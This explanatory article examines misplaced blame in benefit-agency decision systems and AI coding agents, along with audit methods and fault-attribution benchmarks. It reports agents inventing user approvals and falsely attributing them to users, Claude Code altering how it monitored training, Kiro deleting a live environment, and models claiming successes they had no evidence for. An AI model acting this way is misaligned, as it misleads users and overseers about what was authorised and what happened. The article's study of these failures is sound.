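The way a model receives a conversation helps explain how this can happen. The software around the model, often called the harness, joins the messages into one long text. It adds a label at the start of each turn to show who is speaking, usually the user, the assistant (the model itself) or the system (instructions from the company that deploys it), and a marker at the end. The model has learned to treat text under the user's label as a request and text under its own label as something it has already said. It can't see anyone typing, so it has only the labels and the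 content to tell it who said what.

One explanation is that the harness attaches the wrong label. If it labels the agent's reasoning as "user", an order in that reasoning appears to come from the user. The model's claim that the user gave the order is then false but consistent with the record it received. Dwyer at first thought this was the likely cause, because Claude seemed so sure that the words were his.

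The other explanation is that the error comes from the model itself. A language model first learns to continue all kinds of text, including both sides of a conversation. It normally stops at the end of its own turn, but it could go on to write what the user might say next and then act on it. Dwyer became less sure of his first explanation after readers reported similar behaviour in other programs and with other companies' models. Some had noticed it most often in very long conversations, near the limit of what the model can read at once.

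On the forum LessWrong, Edward James Young described something that looks more like the second explanation. He and a colleague had Claude Code monitoring the training of other models. Between checks, it sometimes wrote itself a message beginning with "Human:" and followed the instructions in it, changing how it monitored the training. They saw this with both Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Another user replied with a case from March, in which Claude Code approved its own proposal to save some changes. When he said he hadn't typed the approval, it agreed and said it would disregard the message, so the agent doesn't always insist that the user is responsible.

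Both explanations can be true at once. In May 2026 a user of Cursor, a coding program that can run Claude, complained of messages he had never sent, including one that chose option B from a list. In the thread, *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript*, a Cursor employee confirmed two bugs. Cursor's software was prompting the model to continue finished replies as if they had been interrupted. The model was also copying the markers that identify the user into its own output, where they looked like real messages. Together the bugs created a loop that used up part of the user's paid allowance. Cursor later said that newer versions had made the first bug much less common, but it was still working on the second.

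Anyone with the exact text the harness sent to the model can usually tell which of the two explanations is correct. If words the user never typed are labeled as the user's, the harness put them there or accepted them from somewhere else. If they are labeled as the assistant's and the model still attributes them to the user, the model has misread the conversation. A screenshot of the chat window may not be enough, because it may not show the labels the model received.

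Anthropic has since changed Claude Code to include a statement in automatic notices from background tasks that no human has typed anything, to stop the agent from acting on approvals it has made up. This fits the case from March, where the false approval came immediately after a notice that a background task had finished. Anthropic has also given software a better way to label such notices. According to LiteLLM, which makes software for routing requests to different AI models, Claude Opus 4.8 was the first model to accept messages labelled "system" in the middle of a conversation. Before that, a notice from the harness had to appear under the user's label or the assistant's. Neither change establishes what caused the cases Dwyer collected.

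Anthropic also fixed a fault in Claude Code that resembles the lost payslip. If a user sent a message while the agent was working and the agent then reached its turn limit, the message silently disappeared. The user might have told the agent to stop, but the agent's record would not have included the instruction.

The reports don't show that models have learned to invent the user's permission as a convenient excuse, though one reader of Young's post worried that they could. For example, a coding agent could avoid a difficult test by writing itself a message saying that skipping it was fine. Some of the invented messages in the reports did let the agent finish early, but others gave it more work, such as updating a file. The reports also cover only a handful of cases that people noticed and chose to publish, so we can't use them to estimate how common the fault is. Dwyer saw it several times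 in one day and then not again for months.

### When the company does the explaining

Dwyer had been running Claude Code with its permission checks switched off, which he admits is dangerous, and several readers blamed him for giving it so much access. That access allowed Claude Code to publish the article, but it doesn't explain why the agent invented an instruction to publish and then attributed it to him. Dwyer's choice and the agent's error both contributed to the early publication, but only the agent was responsible for the false statement about who had ordered it.

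Amazon has made a similar argument about its own staff. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, was involved in a 13-hour interruption to one of the company's cloud services the previous December. According to the newspaper's sources, engineers had let Kiro make changes, and it chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Amazon replied that the cause was user error, not AI. It said that an engineer's role had broader permissions than it should have, and that Kiro requests authorisation by default before it acts. Amazon added that the same thing could have happened with any other developer tool or a manual change, and that the interruption had affected only one service in one region.

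Amazon's reasons deserve some weight. Tighter permissions would have prevented the deletion whether Kiro or a person had attempted it, so the permissions were a cause. The engineer also had far more control than a benefit claimant has over an agency's scanner. But by the same reasoning, Kiro's decision was also a cause if an ordinary engineer with the same permissions would have chosen a less drastic repair. Showing that a person could have made the same change doesn't establish that one would have. Amazon also sells Kiro, so it has an interest in an explanation that protects the product's reputation, as in Elish's moral crumple zone.

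Part of the disagreement is obscured because the word "user" is ambiguous here. Amazon meant its own engineer, whose permissions it controlled. For the customers who lost the service, a mistake by that engineer and a bad decision by Kiro are both system faults, because both came from the organisation running the service or its software. Amazon seems to have recognised this in practice, since it afterwards required a second person to review such access to its live systems. That review can catch a bad decision by an engineer or an agent.

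The Kiro dispute is evidence about how a company explains a failure, but it doesn't show that Kiro blamed anyone. An agent could accurately report that it had deleted the environment while its company publicly blamed a person. An agent can also blame a user when its company hasn't, as when Claude Code told Dwyer that the message was his and Anthropic had not said so. Anyone investigating a complaint should keep separate records of the agent's messages, the company's statements and the log of what happened.

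## How can an audit of a decision system find misplaced blame?

An auditor has to look beyond the case file to find out how many noncompliance codes are false. The table lists six ways to do this.

| Method | What the auditor needs | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match logs of incoming documents and calls with closed cases | Logs made before anyone sorts the documents, with times and some way to identify the sender | Responses that reached the agency but not the file | Responses that failed before any log recorded them |
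| Trace a random sample of codes to their causes | Every record connected with each case, and staff time | The false-blame share, with a margin of error | Rare faults, and causes that left no record |
| Contact people whose cases were closed | Working contact details, preferably for a different channel from the one that may have failed | Letters that never arrived, abandoned calls, upload receipts | People who don't reply or don't remember |
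| Submit test cases with known contents | Permission, invented claimants and realistic documents | How often the system loses or misreads a document | Problems that the test documents don't happen to trigger |
| Look for jumps in codes after software releases or outages | Dated codes, and the dates of releases and outages | Faults that start suddenly | Faults that were there from the first day |
| Re-code reversals by whether the agency already held the information | Appeal files and the dates on which documents arrived | Agency errors recorded as "new evidence" | Everyone who never appealed |

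### Searching every closed case

Log matching and the search for jumps can cover the whole caseload with little effort. For each case closed for lack of a response, a matching program searches the intake logs for anything the person sent between the request and the deadline. In the housing-benefit example, it would find the upload in the holding folder. Someone then has to check the match, because the log may show a bank statement when the agency had asked for a payslip. The program should also search by name and date of birth, since a misread case number may be why the document went missing.

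An auditor can also check closures against other data the agency holds. Between August and October 2025 HMRC, the British tax authority, opened enquiries into 23,794 Child Benefit claims and stopped the payments because travel records suggested that the families had left the country. The records included flights that people had booked but never taken, according to The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*. One family did not board after their child had a seizure at the departure gate. In a pilot, HMRC had checked parents' payroll tax records to see whether they were still working in Britain, but it dropped this check when it first expanded the scheme, as Civil Service World's *HMRC dubbed ‘cavalier’ over Child Benefit fraud crackdown* reports. By March 2026 it had found about 13,700 of the families, or 58%, eligible. HMRC could have identified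 many of them from its own records before it wrote to anyone.

An auditor looks for jumps by plotting the number of codes issued each week and marking the dates of software releases and outages. If an office normally issues 500 codes a week and the cases are independent, chance will usually move the count by no more than about 45, so a count of 600 straight after a release needs an explanation. A fault that adds five codes a week is too small to show up this way.

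Some jumps are obvious. Kentucky launched a new benefits system in February 2016, and it wrongly sent at least 25,000 letters telling people they would lose benefits. *Medicaid for millions in America hinges on Deloitte-run systems plagued by errors* (Pradhan and Liss) cites a state auditor's report of roughly 600 known defects within two months of the launch. A smaller jump might come from a new rule or a busy month for renewals. Comparing offices that received the software on different dates, as Indiana's staggered rollout allowed, helps separate these causes from the effects of the software.

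### Tracing a random sample

Neither search gives the false-blame share. For that, the auditor has to draw codes at random and find out what happened in each case.

Federal auditors did something similar after states resumed Medicaid renewals in 2023. HHS Office of Inspector General's *California Generally Completed Medicaid Eligibility Actions During the Unwinding Period* (2024) examined the cases of 140 people, including 35 drawn at random from the 417,027 whose coverage California had ended for procedural reasons over five months. The state had made errors in four of the 35 cases. It should have renewed three people's coverage using data it could already check, and it left the fourth person's name off the termination notice sent to the household.

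One of the four was a 13-year-old. The county sent the family a renewal form due on 21 June. On 14 June it verified electronically that the household's income was low enough for the child to qualify, so it no longer needed the form, which the family may never have returned. The next day, six days before the form was due, it sent a notice ending the child's coverage for failure to complete the renewal. State officials blamed a "system issue" that they could not explain.

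Four out of 35 is 11%, though with so few cases the true share could be from about 3% to 27%. The auditors also counted at least two terminations as correct even though they said the state could not justify them. In one, the file contained no sign that a caseworker had tried to renew an older person's coverage from existing data before sending a form. If both were also wrong, the share in the sample would be 17%.

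The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Ohio Generally Completed Medicaid Eligibility Actions During the Unwinding Period* used the same design and found a clearer case of misplaced blame. In a one-year-old's record, the parent was listed as having failed to verify the family's income, but documents in the state's own systems showed that the parent had responded to its requests. The state restored the child's coverage because of the audit. This was the only wrongful procedural termination among the 35 reviewed in Ohio, so the true share could be anywhere from almost zero to nearly 15%.

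A larger sample narrows the range. Suppose an agency has closed 20,000 cases for noncompliance, and an auditor traces 400 of them and proves that system faults caused 60. The estimated false-blame share is 60/400, or 15%. Its 95% confidence interval, the range that allows for the luck of the draw, is approximately:

0.15 ± 1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 / 400) = 0.15 ± 0.035

The share is therefore probably between 11.5% and 18.5%, which is 2,300 to 3,700 people.

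This calculation assumes that the auditor could determine the cause of every closure. Suppose the cause of 100 of the 400 remains unknown. If users caused all 100, system faults still account for 15% of the sample. If system faults caused all 100, they account for 160 of the 400, or 40%. Before allowing for sampling error, the true share is therefore between 15% and 40%, or between 3,000 and 8,000 people. Tracing 4,000 cases instead of 400 would cut the sampling error to about one percentage point, but this range would stay the same if a quarter of the causes were still unknown.

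Dropping the 100 unknown cases and reporting 60 out of 300, or 20%, is right only if the unknown cases resemble the known ones. They may well not, because an outage that loses people's documents can also stop the log that would have recorded them.

Missing logs widen the range at both ends. Without an intake log, the auditor might prove only 20 system faults in 400 cases, using receipts that users happened to save, and leave 250 cases undetermined. The share of cases caused by system faults could then be anywhere from 5% to 67.5%. An agency that reports only proven faults will look better the fewer records it keeps, so an audit should always publish both figures.

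Missing records can prevent an audit from establishing how many decisions were wrong. HHS Office of Inspector General's *Four States Reviewed Received Increased Medicaid COVID-19 Funding* examined cases in which four states ended people's Medicaid coverage during the pandemic, when federal funding rules allowed few reasons for doing so. It found 26,915 terminations for unallowable reasons. For another 220,113, the states lacked the documentation to show whether the reason was allowed, so the number of unallowable terminations lies between about 27,000 and 247,000.

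In December 2025, with 10,000 enquiries still open, HMRC had confirmed 8% as ineligible. By February, with 500 open, the figure had risen to 41%, according to correspondence published by UK Parliament. It was 39% in July. In January, HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks, told MPs that people in the 5,600 cases still open had not answered letters, calls or other contacts and "were deemed to have left the country", as PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026) reports. An auditor would want to know how many of the roughly 9,600 families eventually found ineligible had never replied.

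The January figures also show that the bounds, which allow for unknown causes, do not allow for wrongly recorded ones. HMRC had then counted 1,109 people as noncompliant. Even if all 5,600 open cases had also been found noncompliant, the total would have been 28%, yet the final figure was about 40%. HMRC had found recording errors in its early data, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026). To catch such errors, a second auditor could retrace perhaps 50 of the 400 cases without seeing the first auditor's answers.

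### Asking people and sending test documents

Users may know about failures that left no record inside the agency. An auditor should ask people whose cases were closed what they received, what they sent and whether they have a receipt. Asking "Why didn't you comply?" assumes that they didn't. If the agency's letters may have gone to the wrong address, the auditor should phone, because another letter to that address may not reach them either.

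People can be quick to get in touch once their money stops. HMRC handled more than 22,500 calls from claimants during its first rollout, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), though some claimants surely called more than once. Others never respond. Most of the Australians whom DEWR asked for information did not, and the auditor has to leave such people in the undetermined group. Memory is also unreliable, and someone who ignored a letter has a reason to say it never came, so a receipt or phone bill is better evidence than either side's recollection.

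An auditor can use test cases to check for lost documents without relying on anyone's memory. The auditor invents claimants, sends in their documents and checks whether each one reaches the right file. If the system loses 4% of documents, 100 test documents have a 98% chance of revealing at least one loss. The documents should include creased letters and dim photographs from old phones, because a clean scan may get through when a real claimant's payslip would not. Somebody also has to keep the invented claimants out of the payments and statistics.

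If all 300 test documents arrive, the true loss rate is probably below 1%. But under the false-blame formula, even a 1% loss rate would make about a quarter of the noncompliance codes false when 97% of users respond. Test cases measure how well the intake process works, so the auditor still needs the sample of real codes.

### Sorting the reversals

Ten of the 35 people in Ohio's procedural sample later regained coverage. The audit gives several reasons for reversals like these, including that people supplied evidence after the cut-off and that children's cases had moved to another parent's file. Ohio had already counted all ten in its monthly reports as terminated for failure to respond, and it did not update those reports.

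For each reversal, an auditor can check whether the agency already had the information on the day it closed the case. Australia's "newly disclosed information" label did not make this clear. The dates on the documents will often show it. If the user says she told a member of staff, the auditor has to rely on staff notes. The Commonwealth Ombudsman recommended that DEWR get its employment service providers to keep better records of what job seekers tell them.

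This method probably takes the least work of the six, since the agency has already investigated the cases. It can't give the false-blame share, because people who appeal are unlikely to be typical. But if the agency finds that it already had half of last year's "new evidence" before the appeals, it will know where to look next.

### Colorado's letters

A noncompliance code can also be false because the letter that asked for the information was faulty. For *Medicaid Correspondence* (2023), the Colorado Office of the State Auditor randomly selected 20 letters from each of the four main types that the state's eligibility system sends, out of almost 840,000 mailed in January and February 2023. Of those 80 letters, 72 (90%) had at least one problem.

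The problems included long sentences, undefined terms and missing greetings, so 90% is not the share of people who wrongly lost coverage. The auditors also sampled 20 letters of each type, regardless of how common the type was, so the figure doesn't estimate the share of all 840,000 letters that had problems.

Some of the problems could cause misplaced blame, though. Nine of the 20 decision notices gave people 59 days to appeal when the rules allow 60. One letter about income gave 29 days to respond instead of 30, so someone who found her payslip on the last day might have thought she was too late. Another notice had blank spaces where the reasons for denial should have been. The volume of mail probably made things worse. One family received 48 letters, totaling 460 pages, in two months, according to the Colorado Office of the State Auditor's *Audit Finds that Members Do Not Always Receive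 Accurate, Complete, or Understandable* (2023).

The auditors also looked for causes. Caseworkers were supposed to review letters before they went out, but if nobody had authorised or held back a letter by 6 pm, the system mailed it. The department had questionnaires from 24 local offices describing many of the same problems, but after a staff member left, it did not know how, or whether, anyone had used them.

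Pradhan and Liss report that an earlier audit, the Colorado Office of the State Auditor's *Medicaid Client Correspondence* (2020), had already found errors in 67% of the notices it sampled, including a letter dated December 2019 that asked for a reply by September 2011. The audit also found eight notices with incomplete or outdated job and income details, which could lead people to send in information the state already had.

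The department made more progress after the second audit. In its own account in the Colorado Office of the State Auditor's *Medicaid Correspondence* (2025), it attributes seven of 20 findings to software defects and says it has fixed all seven. It began tracking likely errors on a monthly dashboard and reports that duplicate approval and denial letters have fallen by at least 95%. State staff now review 100 letters a week. None of these measures would reveal a lost payslip, and the audit did not establish whether anyone lost coverage because of a wrong date. The department could find out by listing everyone who received a wrong deadline and whose case it then closed for a late reply.

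### The records an audit needs

Most of these methods depend on records that an agency has to start keeping before anything goes wrong:

- the time and channel of every incoming document, logged before anyone sorts it, with a reference number for the user
- returned post, bounced emails, and calls that ended before anyone answered
- documents that staff could not match to a case, kept at least until the time for appeals has passed
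- the software version and the rule that produced each code, and any later change to the code
- notes of what people said on the phone or at the counter

HHS Office of Inspector General's *California Generally Completed Medicaid Eligibility Actions During the Unwinding Period* describes a nine-year-old's file that had a note of a parent's visit to the county office but no renewal form. The state said that the parent may have handed in a form that the county failed to upload. The caseworker renewed the child's coverage. If the caseworker had not done so, the note would have been the only sign that the parent had responded, and California had no policy on documenting casework. The recommendation to document such visits was still open on the report's federal web page, with an update due in September 2026.

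The D.C. Office of the Inspector General's *Medicaid Eligibility Determinations Audit* (2025) found required documents missing from 12 of 43 renewal files. These people had been found eligible, so staff had presumably seen evidence for at least some of them. A document missing from such a file is therefore poor evidence that nobody sent it. The auditors also found that three of five people whose coverage had ended never got a termination notice. The system produces the notice automatically unless a caseworker closes the case by hand. Checking five cases revealed this gap, though five are too few to estimate reliably how often people miss a notice.

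The city's human services department disputed the finding on missing documents. It said federal rules had let it set its own retention period until a stricter version took effect in 2026, while the auditors said a three-year minimum already applied. The new rule requires an agency to keep records while a case is active and for three years afterwards. The rule covers a payslip that reached the file, but a payslip in a holding folder may not count as part of anyone's record.

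### Cost, privacy and contractors

Tracing a case properly might take two hours, so 400 cases would take 800 hours. An agency short of staff could reasonably prefer to spend that time answering the phone. It could start with a sample of 100, which has a margin of error of about seven percentage points at a share of 15%, enough to tell a serious problem from a negligible one. Colorado budgeted $1.3 million and the equivalent of 5.4 full-time staff to improve its letters, but that paid for continuing work on a whole system.

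Errors cost money too, though an agency may not notice the loss. HMRC estimated gross savings of £60 million from the first 23,794 enquiries, against an initial assumption of £128 million for the year. According to the National Audit Office, it still estimated a return of £14 for every pound spent on the scheme. A scheme can wrongly stop payments to most of the families it selects and still make money, so financial return is a poor guide to whether it needs an audit.

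Privacy is a more difficult objection. Tracing a case may mean reading someone's medical letters, and a search for misfiled documents will turn up strangers' payslips. A phone call can reveal to a relative that someone claims benefits. Much of the matching needs only a name, a case number, a time and a type of document, so the agency can keep the log for years and delete the contents sooner. It can also store a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from a file, to check whether a document sent on appeal is identical to an earlier upload. The fingerprints won't match if the user photographs the same payslip again. Someone will still have to read some private papers, so the agency should limit access to a few auditors with a duty of confidentiality.

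Contractors often run the software and hold its logs, and they may call the logs proprietary or charge for extracting them. The agency has the most leverage before it signs the contract, when it can require access and a standard format, but it can still negotiate later. After the 2020 audit, Colorado obtained a $5 million credit towards additional work from Deloitte, which operates its eligibility system. Deloitte's staff now also review 100 letters a month. The state's own reviewers should check some of the same letters, because a contractor has an interest in finding few faults in its own system. If a contractor won't produce a log, the auditor can count every case that depends on it as undetermined and publish the resulting upper bound on false codes, since a high figure, such as 40%, would give the contractor a good reason to produce it.

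Auditors can miss misplaced blame if they check only whether staff followed the rules. In Ohio, the post office returned a six-year-old's renewal form and then a reminder sent to the same address. A caseworker tried two phone numbers but reached nobody. The federal auditors judged the termination correct because the caseworker had followed the procedure. But the state listed the child under "failure to respond" even though it had good evidence that the family had never received the request. In California, the auditors approved a termination after the county had sent a form and two reminders and recorded no reply. The records they reviewed could not rule out that a reply had been lost.

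These audits served their purpose, and checking rules has advantages. Two auditors will usually agree on whether a notice went out ten days before a termination, but they may disagree about why a family stayed silent. Checking the rules also uncovered the case of the Ohio parent who had responded. Auditors can keep that test and also look in each case for evidence, apart from the gap in the file, that the person received the request and didn't answer it. There was no such evidence for the six-year-old's family.

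## How can an AI agent be tested for misplaced blame?

A tester can check whether an AI agent misplaces blame by causing a failure herself. She takes a task the agent normally completes, plants one fault, lets the task fail, and asks the agent what went wrong. Because she knows the true cause, she can mark the answer right or wrong. This is not always possible with a closed case, where someone investigating may never find out why a document is missing.

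### Three faults with the same result

Suppose an agency uses an agent to file documents for housing benefit claims. In a normal run, a claimant uploads her March payslip, and the agent uses a tool to attach it to her case, number 4471. The tester makes three faulty versions:

- The claimant uploads her February payslip by mistake (a user fault).
- The tester edits one step in the agent's log so that the agent attaches the payslip to case 4417, then lets it carry on from there (an agent fault).
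- The tool reports that it attached the payslip but saves nothing (an environment fault).

Every version ends with no March payslip in the file, so the agent can't work out the cause from the result alone. The operator could also have caused the environment fault. One planted fault in *TRACE* (2026) is an outdated policy file that lets invoices under $50,000 skip the procurement department, although the current limit is $25,000. An agent that follows the file sends a $45,000 invoice to the wrong office, though neither the agent nor the user has made a mistake.

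The tester also has to decide what the agent could have known. If the tool falsely reports success and the agent has no way to open the file, "I don't know" is the right answer. If the agent could have checked the file, it should have before blaming anyone.

### Two rates, and why both are needed

The table shows invented results for 100 runs of each version.

| True cause | Agent blames the user | Agent blames itself | Agent blames the environment | Agent says the cause is unknown |
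|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | 70 | 20 | 4 | 6 |
| Agent | 15 | 65 | 12 | 8 |
| Environment | 25 | 10 | 50 | 15 |

The false-blame rate is the fraction of the agent's own faults that it blames on the user, here 15 out of 100 (15%). The false self-blame rate is the fraction of the user's faults that the agent blames on itself, here 20%. The environment row needs a separate rate because a claimant blamed for a broken tool is no better off than one blamed for the agent's mistake. Here the agent blames the claimant for 25% of environment faults.

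An agent can get a perfect score on one rate without looking at any evidence:

| Agent | False-blame rate | False self-blame rate | Correct cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent in the example | 15% | 20% | 62% |
| Always apologises | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Always blames the user | 100% | 0% | 33% |
| Always says the cause is unknown | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A company that measured only how often its agent wrongly blames users could get a perfect result by training the agent to apologise for everything. The last row shows why the tester should also publish how often the agent names the correct cause.

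The false-blame share depends on both rates and on how often each kind of fault happens in real use. Suppose the agent in the example handles 1,000 failures, of which users cause 700, the agent 100 and the environment 200. It blames the user 555 times and is wrong in 65 of those cases, or 12%. If users cause only 100 of the failures, the agent 300 and the environment 600, it blames the user 265 times and is wrong in 195 of those cases, or 74%. The agent behaves the same way in both scenarios, so a good test result doesn't guarantee that it will usually be right when it blames the user.

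### Making sure the planted fault is the cause

Planting a fault in a successful run often doesn't make it fail. *VERSE* (2026) planted 3,868 single faults in successful runs, and only 1,382 (36%) caused failure. Who&When Pro, a collection of 12,326 failed runs described in *ReCast* (2026), includes only runs in which the planted error changed the outcome.

Even that check can mislead, because agents don't behave identically every time. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) found that two fault-free runs of the same task by the same model ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. A tester should therefore repeat each task several times with and without the fault.

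Planting can also leave clues that no real failure would. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CatchBench*, set five conditions for a planted fault:

- it matches a documented kind of failure
- nobody can detect it just from traces of how it was planted
- the faulty runs otherwise resemble clean ones
- the label doesn't depend on the method under test
- people have confirmed that the fault is real

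Neither of their two sets of planted faults met all five. In one set, the editing left a mark that a simple program could find every time. The agent fault in the payslip example carries a similar risk, because the model never chose case 4417 and its reasoning before the edited step may not fit that choice.

An agent also can't explain a fault it hasn't noticed. Kraishan planted tool failures in 24 tasks and ran six models on them. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an error message, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials with no planted fault, although some of those runs contained genuine errors. Telling the agent to check each result made no difference. A tool that loses a payslip while reporting success gives no error message, so a test that used only error messages would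 probably make the agent look better than it is.

In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave six models 100 tasks in which a tool had visibly failed, for instance because an attachment was missing. In 22.8% of replies, the model claimed a success it had no evidence for. Such a reply blames nobody, but if an agent tells a claimant that her payslip is on file, she won't send it again and may later receive a noncompliance code.

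Requiring the models to state the status, the evidence, the limitation and the next action cut these false claims to 0.8%, and the share of useful replies rose from 74.9% to 98.8%. The tasks included no working tools, so the study can't show whether the same instruction would make an agent doubt a real success. Among the three models tested first, false claims were most common (85%) when the request pressed the model to choose an answer. Those tasks also differed from the others in content, but the result is still a reason to include "cause unknown" in any list of causes an agent must choose from.

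### An auditor that copies the first accusation

When several organisations' agents work on one case, an investigator may have only the reports that the agents filed. In *Audit Without Verification*, Arslan (2026) tested whether another model could find a fault from such reports. Six agents each handled one step of an invented supply chain, from certifying raw materials to receiving goods in a shop. Arslan planted one defect in the paperwork at one of the first five steps, either a quantity that contradicted earlier figures or a missing record. The 480 basic cases were spread evenly over those five steps, and each had a matching version without the defect.

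An agent that noticed something wrong could flag it, describe it and name the step where it thought the defect began. The agents did not see one another's reports. An auditor, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, then tried to identify the step where the defect actually began, using either the reports and the initial paperwork or the full documents.

When OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini ran the chain, the auditor was right in 26.0% of cases using the reports and 63.9% using the documents. When Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 ran it, the auditor did about equally well with either source (63.2% and 63.3%). Claude's agents usually made better suggestions about where the problem originated, whereas GPT-4.1 mini's agents named the first step in 95% of their accusations about missing records.

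In 59.5% of the GPT cases, no agent named the true origin of the failure. In those cases, the auditor identified the origin 4.1% of the time from the reports and 60.3% of the time from the documents. Guessing among the five steps would have been right 20% of the time.

To find out why, Arslan deleted only the clause "Suspected origin: step *N*" from each report. The table shows how often the auditor then named the right step.

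| Chain model | Did any agent name the true origin? | With the clause | Without it | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | No | 4.1% | 45.2% | +41.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Yes | 70.5% | 55.7% | −14.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No | 8.7% | 35.4% | +26.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Yes | 80.6% | 71.6% | −9.0 |

The agents' conclusion therefore helped the auditor when right and badly misled it when wrong. Something else also hindered the auditor, since 45.2% is still well below the 60.3% it reached from the documents.

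Arslan combines the two effects in a formula for the overall change in accuracy:

Δ = *P*(wrong) × Δ<sub>wrong</sub> + *P*(correct) × Δ<sub>correct</sub>

*P*(wrong) is the fraction of cases in which no agent names the true origin, and Δ<sub>wrong</sub> is the change that deleting the clause makes in those cases. For the GPT chain, the weights are 59.5% and 40.5%:

0.595 × 41.2 − 0.405 × 14.7 = 18.6 points

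For the Claude chain, they are about 27% and 73%, which gives a gain of less than one point. With these effects, the clause is worth deleting only if the agents are wrong more than about 26% of the time in the GPT chain and 25% in the Claude chain, so the Claude chain was close to the point where deletion makes no difference.

Arslan reports an overall gain of only 9.5 points (from 26.0% to 35.5%), which doesn't match the GPT result. The overall accuracies seem to cover a different set of cases, because combining 4.1% and 70.5% with these weights gives 31.0%, not 26.0%. The effects within each group are better evidence than either total.

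Stronger auditors had the same weakness. In the GPT cases where no agent had named the true origin, deleting the clause raised GPT-5's accuracy from 5.0% to 28.1% and Claude Sonnet 5's from 13.5% to 52.5%. In a second invented setting, software delivery, the gains were larger and deletion did no clear harm. The harm therefore depends on whether the rest of the record contains enough evidence to find the origin without the agents' help.

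The auditor rarely started an accusation itself. It accused nobody in 7,996 cases with no defect and no alarm from any agent. But when an agent had raised a false alarm, the auditor named an innocent party in 34.4% of the GPT cases and 62.6% of the Claude cases, even though its instructions said there might be no defect. When earlier instructions stated that there was a defect, the auditor accepted this in most of the cases with no defect or alarm. The tester in the payslip example should therefore ask "What happened?" rather than "What did the claimant do wrong?"

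Another experiment suggests that agents also copy accusations from one another. In *POIROT*, Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues (2026) had twelve agents in a simulated trading firm vote privately on which of them had caused a planted fault. When the agents read each other's assessments before voting, accuracy fell by 49 percentage points for two of the three models tested. Most of the assessments mentioned a harmless oddity in the data, and the votes shifted towards the analyst who had handled it.

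### Two ideas that failed

Arslan had set out to test a different hypothesis, registered publicly before the data came in, that agents would be worse at flagging defects when told that responsibility was shared, and that this effect would grow as the six steps were divided among more companies (one, three or six). The study did not detect this growth. The estimates were 1.1 percentage points for GPT-4.1 mini and −1.3 for Claude Haiku 4.5, and both confidence intervals included zero. Shared responsibility did seem to make agents worse at telling defective cases from clean ones, by about 4 to 6 points regardless of the number of companies. But Arslan had not registered that comparison, and for GPT-4.1 mini the result depended on the wording.

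The agents were also less likely to name the true origin when the defect began at their own company. With six companies, GPT-4.1 mini's agents named it in 6.1% of those cases, compared with 37.2% when the defect began at another company. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 18.5% and 63.8%. This gap may not mean the agents were protecting their companies, because an agent at the step where the defect began received paperwork that already contained it and so had good reason to think the problem had started earlier.

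Arslan checked this using chains in which one company ran all six steps and no agent had a rival to blame. Accuracy one step after the defect still ranged from 5.4% to 97.7%, depending on where the defect was. At matching positions, accuracy was almost the same with three companies as with one. The apparent self-protection came from the agents' positions in the chain.

The payslip test could go wrong in the same way. If the agent's log shows a successful upload to case 4417, the agent may honestly conclude that the claimant gave the wrong number. The tester can give the same log to a model that played no part in the task, much as in Li and colleagues' role-swap test. If that model blames the claimant just as often, the log is probably misleading both. If the two models disagree, the tester knows which is wrong because she planted the cause.

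### How well models find the faulty step

In several benchmarks, a model reads the trace of a failed run and tries to find the decisive error, usually the earliest step that, if corrected, would have led to success. The best-known, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents. According to Arslan, the best method in 2025 identified the right agent in 53.5% of runs and the exact step in 14.2%.

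Scores have since risen considerably. In November 2026, *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) reached 46.7% for the exact step by selecting the parts of the trace that led to the final result. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, the method found the exact step in 46.2% of runs and the right agent in 69.6%. But the model also received the correct answer to each task, which an investigator may not have. It did not receive the answers on LongRCA, a set of 1,140 runs averaging 156 steps, and its best score there was 23.6%.

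Planted faults are hard to locate too. In *VERSE*, a supervising model correctly identified the type of fault on its first guess in 62.0% of failed runs, but identified the exact step in only 36.9%. Better records can help. Arslan cites *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), which reports gains of up to 76% when a model reads the full trace instead of only the agents' outputs.

The labelling rules for these runs limit what the scores can show about users. Annotators for *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), the paper that introduced Who&When, had to choose one agent even if none had made an obvious mistake. A failure caused by an impossible request would therefore count against an agent, and a model could score perfectly without ever checking whether the user caused the failure.

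Adding the user to the list would create a different problem. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that correcting any one of several steps might have prevented the failure, and that the convention is to choose the earliest. In a conversation, the user's request nearly always comes first. If a claimant writes "attach my payslip" without giving the month and the agent picks the wrong month without asking, the convention would blame the claimant. A test for misplaced blame needs a "both" category for failures to which the user and the agent each contributed.

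### Dividing fault between user and agent

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) did include that category in *Lost in Simulation*. They studied τ-Bench, a test in which an agent handles shop customers' requests and a language model usually plays the customer. They also recruited people to play the customer, then labelled by hand 45 failed conversations with each kind of customer.

| Source of the failure | Human customers | Simulated customers |
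|---|---|---|
| User | 62.2% | 40.0% |
| Agent | 24.5% | 48.9% |
| Both | 11.1% | 2.2% |
| Other | 2.2% | 8.9% |

People cause many failures, at least in this setting, so an agent that apologised every time would often be wrong. But the samples are small, the agent was the fairly old GPT-4o, and the participants were following instructions for invented errands. Some failures attributed to users came from ambiguous messages, which a better agent might have questioned. The agent also succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%) than with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%). Testers should therefore base the user faults they plant on real conversations with a range of people, because simulated customers tend to make fewer and different mistakes.

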